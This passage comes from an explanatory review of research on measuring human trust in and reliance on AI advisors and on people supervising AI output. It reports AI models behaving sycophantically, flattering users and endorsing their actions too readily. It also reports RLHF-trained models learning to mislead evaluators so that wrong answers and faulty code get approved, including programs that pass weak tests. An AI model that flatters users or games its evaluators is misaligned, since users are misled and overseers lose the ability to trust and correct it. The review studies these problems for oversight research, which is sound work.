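The trust rating averaged four items on whether the advisor was honest, was competent, was loyal and consistently gave its best answer. Participants rated the AI advisor 0.92 standard deviations higher than the human advisor, so a random person with an AI advisor would give a higher rating than a random person with a human advisor about 74% of the time. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed it was human, but the difference in trust remained when the researchers excluded the doubters.

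None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The data are consistent with people who had an AI advisor giving between about £8 less and £3 more than people who had a human advisor.

There is no wrong amount to give to charity, so it would be a mistake to call this underreliance on a trusted advisor or to praise people for resisting the advisor. Others may dislike a person's choice to keep the whole prize, but a researcher can't score it as an error.

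The result also doesn't rule out that trust had an influence. When advisors named an amount, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same one on average, and Maier and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the similar donations. If two advisors recommend the same thing, it may make little difference which one people listen to.

Advisors also often affirmed what people already planned to do (87% of AI advisors and 47% of human advisors, by the researchers' coding). Suppose a woman plans to give £30, and the chatbot tells her that amount is generous and sensible. She will give £30 whether she takes the advice or ignores it, so her weight of advice is undefined.

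A stronger test would have each advisor argue for either £20 or £70, chosen at random. If people gave more weight to AI advice, the difference between the £20 and £70 groups would be larger with AI advisors than with human ones. The experiment would show whether people act on the extra trust they report, but it still wouldn't measure overreliance.

### When people trust the worse advisor

A model's approval of users can affect their ratings more directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on how this affects users.

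In the first two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute taken from an online forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of sycophantic replies | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
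|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more, rated their replies as better and were more willing to use them again. If the forum's verdicts were right, people in the first two experiments put more trust in the less trustworthy model. A company that used trust ratings to choose between two such versions of a chatbot would pick the one that misleads users.

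The outcomes were still ratings. The researchers asked people how willing they were to apologize, but did not observe whether anyone did. Someone who feels fully justified after a chat might apologize the next day because she misses her friend. In the third experiment, it is also harder to say the advice was wrong, because some participants may have been in the right.

Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so they could measure the influence of the advice by comparing groups. Unlike counting switches, this doesn't require knowing what each person thought beforehand, so it works for personal questions, on which people may not have a first answer to record.

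In the second experiment, the effects were stronger among people who thought the advisor was objective. This fits the idea that trust makes advice more influential, but accepting the advice could also increase trust. Someone who has accepted an advisor's view that she did nothing wrong has a reason to call that advisor objective.

### When people report their own behavior

Researchers can't easily watch what people do in the weeks after a chat about their health or marriage, so they may ask people whether they followed the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice,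 compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions.

A person's statement that she followed an AI's advice is a self-report of behavior, which differs from both an attitude and an observed act. The statement is about an event, so it can be false even if she is sincere. Nobody can check her trust rating against a record, because it is about her own expectations.

| What researchers record | Example | What can go wrong |
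|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Rating an advisor as honest and competent | People may not act on it |
| Intention | Rating how willing one is to apologize | Circumstances or feelings change |
| Reported behavior | Saying weeks later that one followed the advice | People forget, want to please, or interpret "followed" loosely |
| Observed behavior | Changing an answer after a conversation | The reason for the act is unclear |

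Suppose a chatbot advises a man to go to bed earlier, drink less coffee and see his doctor. He goes to bed early twice, as he had already planned, and later sincerely reports that he followed the advice. A researcher with records of his sleep, coffee and appointments might say that he mostly didn't follow it.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think is expected, but still write that 75% of participants "followed" the advice and that chatbots have a substantial influence on behavior. The estimate of that influence depends on how accurate the reports were. If everyone who followed the advice said so, but 40% of those who didn't follow it also said they had, the true rates would be about 59% for personal problems and 33% for hobbies, and the gap between the groups would be 27 points instead of 16. But if people felt more pressure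 to say yes after discussing a serious problem than a hobby, the true gap could be smaller than 16 points or even zero.

People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to later report following it. This could mean that intentions predict behavior, or that people remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent with it. To find out, researchers could focus on advice that leaves a record when followed, such as booking an appointment or sending a job application, and ask some participants for proof.

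Even accurate reports would not give a rate of overreliance. The researchers screened the chatbot's messages for harmful advice and estimated that only 0.09% would have contained any without the screening. Following mostly sound advice may be reasonable. Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, which they see as poor calibration. But high stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, which doesn't have to mean following it less often. If the advice was equally good for serious and minor problems, people who checked it properly could still have followed it equally often for both.

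### Why a switch is harder to define in a conversation

In a standard judge-advisor trial, the advice is a single answer that stays the same whatever the person does. Conversations differ in several ways. First, a chatbot can argue for its answer. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues had half of the students converse with the assistant and gave the other half only a one-line message with its answer. The answers were equally accurate, but students adopted the final wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a one-line message.

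A switch may therefore show that someone trusts the advisor, or only that she found this argument convincing. This could explain why students followed an assistant they rated as unreliable. They knew its record but may have been responding to an explanation that sounded right. A chatbot's reasons can also lower reliance. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

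Arguments can also help people reject wrong answers. In the early conversations without feedback, students in Experiment 3 accepted true claims much more often than false ones. With one-line messages, they did not (25% for true claims and 32% for false ones). Across all four experiments, the gap between acceptance of true and false claims was about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident in their first answer, and close to zero when they were 50% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so arguments may seldom help them tell true claims from false ones.

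A switch rate measures how often people switch to the AI's answer, whether an argument or flattery persuaded them. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of participants adopting the AI's answer were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

An AI advisor's advice can also change during the conversation. The AI advisors gave up their position in 4% of conversations, nearly always when they had been arguing for a false answer. If a participant objects, the advisor concedes, and she keeps her answer, the score counts her as having resisted wrong advice, even though she agrees with the last thing the advisor told her. When the advisor conceded after an initial disagreement, only 8% of participants adopted its original answer, compared with 71% when it held firm.

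Even the starting point of the advice depends on the user. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested less than £37 on average. The model had largely adapted its advice to the users, so a researcher who took £97 as "the AI's advice" would wrongly conclude that people had barely followed it. A chatbot that adapts this readily also produces few disagreements, so there are few cases from which to calculate the switch fraction and RSR.

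Another difficulty is that one reply can contain many claims. In Experiment 4, the AI sometimes defended the right answer with a wrong detail. Several of these conversations were about whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. The AI put the height of Mount Everest on that scale at about 0.15 mm, nearly four times the correct height. A participant who adopted the answer and believed the figure relied on the AI appropriately for the answer and overrelied on it for the figure, but her switch counts only once.

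The problem is greater with practical advice. Suppose a chatbot makes five suggestions about a back injury, four sound and one harmful. One patient follows only the four sound ones, while another follows the harmful one and three of the sound ones. Both followed 80% of the advice, and both would truthfully say that they followed it. Scoring each suggestion separately would show that only the second patient overrelied, but someone with medical knowledge would have to judge every suggestion, and the researcher would have to decide how much worse it is to follow a harmful suggestion than to ignore a sound one.

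Jones and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking participants for an answer before each conversation, using questions with two options, and telling the AI which option to defend. This made overreliance measurable, but it also made the conversations less like ordinary ones, in which people often have no answer yet and the chatbot has no fixed position to defend. Researchers could keep the conversations more ordinary by letting people ask what they like and comparing their final decisions with those of a random group that had no chatbot, though they would still need to know which decisions were mistakes.

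## Which measures suit studies of people who supervise AI

Some people have to decide whether an AI system's work is good enough for others to use. For example, a programmer may have ten minutes to approve or reject a long code change that an AI system wrote. She can't check every line, so she may ask a second AI system to look for faults. AI developers depend on similar judgments, because they use people's ratings to train and test new models. Researchers use the terms "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" for the problem of keeping such judgments accurate as AI systems become more capable.

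*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that people who get an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Their review could then be worthless, even though they had formally approved every output.

The most important quantity in this setting is how often supervisors approve wrong work:

- wrong acceptance rate = wrong outputs approved / all wrong outputs
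- wrong rejection rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

A supervisor who rejects everything has a wrong acceptance rate of zero and is useless, so researchers need both rates.

The programmer can overrely on the assistant as well as on the system that wrote the code. If the assistant passes a faulty change and she approves it, she has overrelied on both. If the assistant finds fault with a sound change and she rejects it, she has overrelied on the assistant but underrelied on the system that wrote the code. Overreliance on the assistant covers both cases, so a study that reports only this measure doesn't show how much faulty code was approved.

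### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes errors harder to notice. Developers using RLHF typically train a program to predict people's ratings, then train the model to produce outputs that the program scores highly.

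Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. For programming, the training used whether the program passed two simple tests as a substitute for human ratings.

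| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. A developer who saw only the approvals would have concluded that training had improved them.

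The first row also shows why wrong rejections matter. Evaluators' overall error rate rose by 15.6 percentage points in that set-up, but approvals rose by only 6. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, wrong acceptances must have risen by about 10.8 percentage points as a share of all outputs and wrong rejections by about 4.8, which means evaluators also became worse at recognizing right answers.

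Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs. The models were small even for 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

Wen and colleagues scored behavior, counting an output as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was right. Their main results include no rating of trust in the model. If evaluators had judged each model's outputs in a separate block and then rated their trust in that model, the ratings could have shown whether evaluators sensed a problem they couldn't find in individual outputs. But if trust had risen along with wrong acceptances, the ratings would have misled the developer as much as the approvals did.

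### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied supervisors who had an AI assistant. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers also built a fact-checking system that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts on 1,918 sentences were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

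The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the system's output. The table shows three groups' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
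| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row and the system's accuracy. Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the system was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the system was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues measured overreliance by comparing people who had assistance with people who had none. This comparison accounts for sentences that are hard for everyone, since even people without assistance misjudged 38.5% of the sentences that the system got wrong. But they split the results by whether the system was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so the figures don't show how often people approved inaccurate sentences. A developer worried about misinformation would want to know that.

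After the pool of participants had more practice, people without assistance reached 74.1% accuracy on these sentences, and the quotations no longer detectably helped. Showing everything, including the system's confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. A company that tested its assistant only on beginners could therefore choose one that later makes its supervisors less accurate.

Participants rated the assistance as not at all, somewhat or extremely helpful, but Jain and colleagues describe no trust scale. A trust scale could have helped explain why the group that saw the system argue for both verdicts did no better or worse than people without assistance. The researchers suggest that this group may have ignored the arguments. Ratings of the quotations and arguments could have shown whether people had read and distrusted them or had no opinion because they hadn't read them.

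### Judges of AI debates

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Ideally, each system exposes the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical topic, such as US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They then read a debate or questioned the adviser for three rounds, and chose again.

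| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Right first answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

People with a single adviser abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones, but became much more confident. The improvement with debate was statistically significant. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because the debate group started ten points lower and chance could easily explain the difference in final accuracy.

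Unlike Carro and colleagues, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) separate switches toward a right adviser from switches toward a wrong one. In their earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. If a single adviser disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong.

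These switches account for only about half of the wrong acceptances. In 90 other sessions, the adviser supported a wrong answer the judge already held, and the judge kept it 81% of the time. Relative self-reliance (RSR) would leave out those 90 sessions. Across all sessions with a single adviser, judges accepted 63% of the adviser's wrong positions and rejected 16% of its right ones.

When a person judges a debate between two AI systems, the meaning of reliance is unclear, because every final answer agrees with one of the systems. Researchers can still score whether the judge accepted a false claim. A trust question would have to specify whether it was about one debater, both of them or debate as a procedure.

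Both teams measured judges' confidence in their answers, not their trust in the AI. This differs from most research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis found subjective measures in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Trust ratings would have been useful because confidence rose most with the single adviser. If trust did too, an organization that chose its procedure by trust ratings would choose the single adviser, which didn't improve accuracy.

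### A test of calibrated deference

To test whether supervisors defer to an AI system mainly where it does better than they do, researchers can take four steps:

1. Sort cases into groups that supervisors can tell apart, such as by type of task or by the AI's stated confidence.
2. Estimate the AI's accuracy in each group, and each supervisor's accuracy without help.
3. For each group, calculate how often the supervisor follows the AI when they disagree.
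4. Plot this share against the probability that the AI is right.

The benchmark is to defer when the AI is more likely than the supervisor to be right, which is what Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker would do if all errors were equally bad. A supervisor who followed this rule perfectly would defer in 100% of disagreements where the AI is more accurate than she is and 0% where it is less accurate. On yes-or-no questions, whichever of the two is more accurate in a group of cases is also right in most of their disagreements in that group.

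The next table applies the rule to the fact-checking experiment. The accuracy figures come from Jain and colleagues and are based on the majority answer of several people. Hana and Ivan are invented.

| | System's low-confidence sentences | All other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 60% | 92% |
| People right without help | 71% | 82% |
| The rule | Keep own answer | Follow the system |
| Hana follows the system | 30% | 90% |
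| Ivan follows the system | 60% | 60% |

If Hana's and Ivan's disagreements with the system are each split evenly between the two columns, both follow it 60% of the time overall. But Hana's deference is 60 points higher where the system is more accurate, while Ivan's is the same in both columns. Each person's difference between columns is a simple score for calibrated deference.

Ivan may not know where the system is weak, or he may not know where he is weak himself. Researchers could tell which by asking him to estimate the system's accuracy and his own for each group of sentences, but not from his decisions alone.

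An organization can also apply the rule for its supervisors. Jain and colleagues used the system's verdict where the system was confident and the majority answer of unassisted people elsewhere. Accuracy over all sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the system alone, and it reached 91.3% when the people had quotations. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the 89.3% and 91.3% figures may be slightly too high.

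The rule changes when one error does more damage than the other. If approving a faulty code change does nine times as much damage as rejecting a sound one, a supervisor should approve a change only if it is at least 90% likely to be sound, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

### How many wrong outputs a study needs

Suppose researchers hope that a new assistant will reduce the wrong acceptance rate from 30% to 20%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of judgments of wrong outputs in each group:

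n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

Here 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, each group has to make about 2,900 judgments for 290 of them to be about wrong outputs.

The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but a careless reviewer will probably accept several wrong outputs. To correct for this, researchers multiply the formula's result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1.

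| Outputs per person | Wrong outputs per person | Judgments of wrong outputs needed | People per group | All judgments per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 290 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 5 | 406 | 82 | 4,100 |
| 200 | 20 | 841 | 43 | 8,600 |

Longer sessions reduce the number of people needed but greatly increase the total work. The wrong outputs also have to vary between participants, because if everyone sees the same five faulty code changes, the result may depend on what is unusual about those five.

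By this standard, the groups in the fact-checking experiment were just large enough. Each group made very roughly 470 judgments of difficult sentences that the system got wrong, equivalent to about 300 independent judgments if the correlation is 0.1. The debate experiment was much too small. Its 80 people with a single adviser made one final judgment each, and the adviser was wrong in perhaps half of those cases. With about 40 such cases per group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of around 30 percentage points.

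Carro and colleagues faced a related problem when some judges discussed a debate in a shared chat room. Judges in the same room influence each other, so the researchers treated each room as one unit in their statistical tests. Researchers can likewise treat all of one reviewer's judgments as one unit.

### Planting errors

If researchers plant enough errors to make half of the outputs wrong, each group needs only about 580 independent judgments instead of 2,900. But supervisors have more reason to check when the AI is wrong more often, so the experiment could overstate how carefully they check at work.

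Statistical adjustment solves only part of this problem. Suppose supervisors approve 20% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, 18% of the approved work is wrong. If only 10% of outputs are wrong, the figure falls to 2.4%. Researchers can convert one figure into the other only if they assume that supervisors would behave the same way at both error rates.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from after RLHF passed all three to five tests. If researchers had planted errors like those from before RLHF, they would have underestimated how often evaluators approve the trained model's mistakes.

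It is therefore better to collect real errors and show them more often. Jain and colleagues did something similar by selecting sentences on which their system had low confidence. The system was wrong on about 40% of these, compared with 12% of all sentences. But those sentences were also harder for people, so the results may not apply to errors the system makes with high confidence.

Researchers can measure the effect of the error rate by assigning some supervisors to a 10% rate and others to 30%. They can also keep the rate natural for most of a session and add errors only near the end, so that people have little time to adjust. Either way, they should not tell participants that the system is right 90% of the time and then show them one that is right half the time. Participants might sensibly report low trust afterward, but their ratings would reveal little about the real system.

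### Five designs for one study

Suppose a company wants to choose between two assistants for people who review AI-written code. One shows evidence of possible faults, and the other also gives a verdict. The company randomly assigns each reviewer to one assistant and knows which code changes are faulty. Researchers from each of the five schools would design the study differently.

| Preferred measure | Design | Main result |
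|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | After each block, reviewers rate their trust and distrust of the coding system and the assistant, and their confidence in themselves | Which assistant they trust more, and why |
| Advice-taking | Reviewers decide, see the assistant's output and decide again | How often they change their decision |
| Trust game | Reviewers stake money on the assistant's handling of changes they won't see, while its maker earns money from approvals | How much they stake |
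| Gaze and bodily signals | An eye tracker records time spent on the code, evidence and verdict, each in a separate panel | How much they check before approving |
| Reliance scored against correctness | Reviewers approve or reject a mix of sound and faulty changes | Wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and calibrated deference |

Some designs need extra groups of reviewers. Asking about trust could affect behavior, so half of the reviewers should get the questionnaire only at the end. Giving a first answer before seeing the assistant's output can change reliance, so some reviewers should see the output from the start. The evidence-only assistant gives no verdict to switch to, so researchers would have to compare its users' decisions with those of reviewers who had no assistant.

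To compare the measures, the company could collect all five in one session and see which best predicts reviewers' wrong acceptances on new code a week later. The wrong acceptance rate from that session has an advantage because it measures the same behavior. But if each reviewer saw only five faulty changes, that rate would be noisy, and another measure might improve the prediction.

- If trust ratings improved it, the company would have a reason to keep asking reviewers about trust.
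- If reviewers who changed their decisions more often also approved more faulty code, the company could monitor these changes in daily work, where nobody yet knows which code is faulty.
- If reviewers made most of their wrong acceptances without looking at the evidence, gaze would be valuable because software could warn them before the approval took effect.
- If reviewers who staked more money later approved more of the faulty changes from which the assistant's maker profited, and trust ratings didn't predict this, the trust game would have measured something that the questionnaire missed.

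Advocates of questionnaires could object that wrong acceptances are not the only outcome that matters, since an assistant can't help reviewers who refuse to use it. The company could therefore let reviewers choose in the second session whether to work with the assistant. If trust ratings predicted that choice but not wrong acceptances, the company could use them to predict whether reviewers will adopt the assistant, but not to judge whether their approvals are safe.

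Reviewers might also report more trust in the assistant that gives verdicts but approve more faulty code when using it. In that case, the company should choose the safer assistant, which shows only evidence. Its lower trust ratings would suggest that some reviewers may stop using it unless someone explains the choice.
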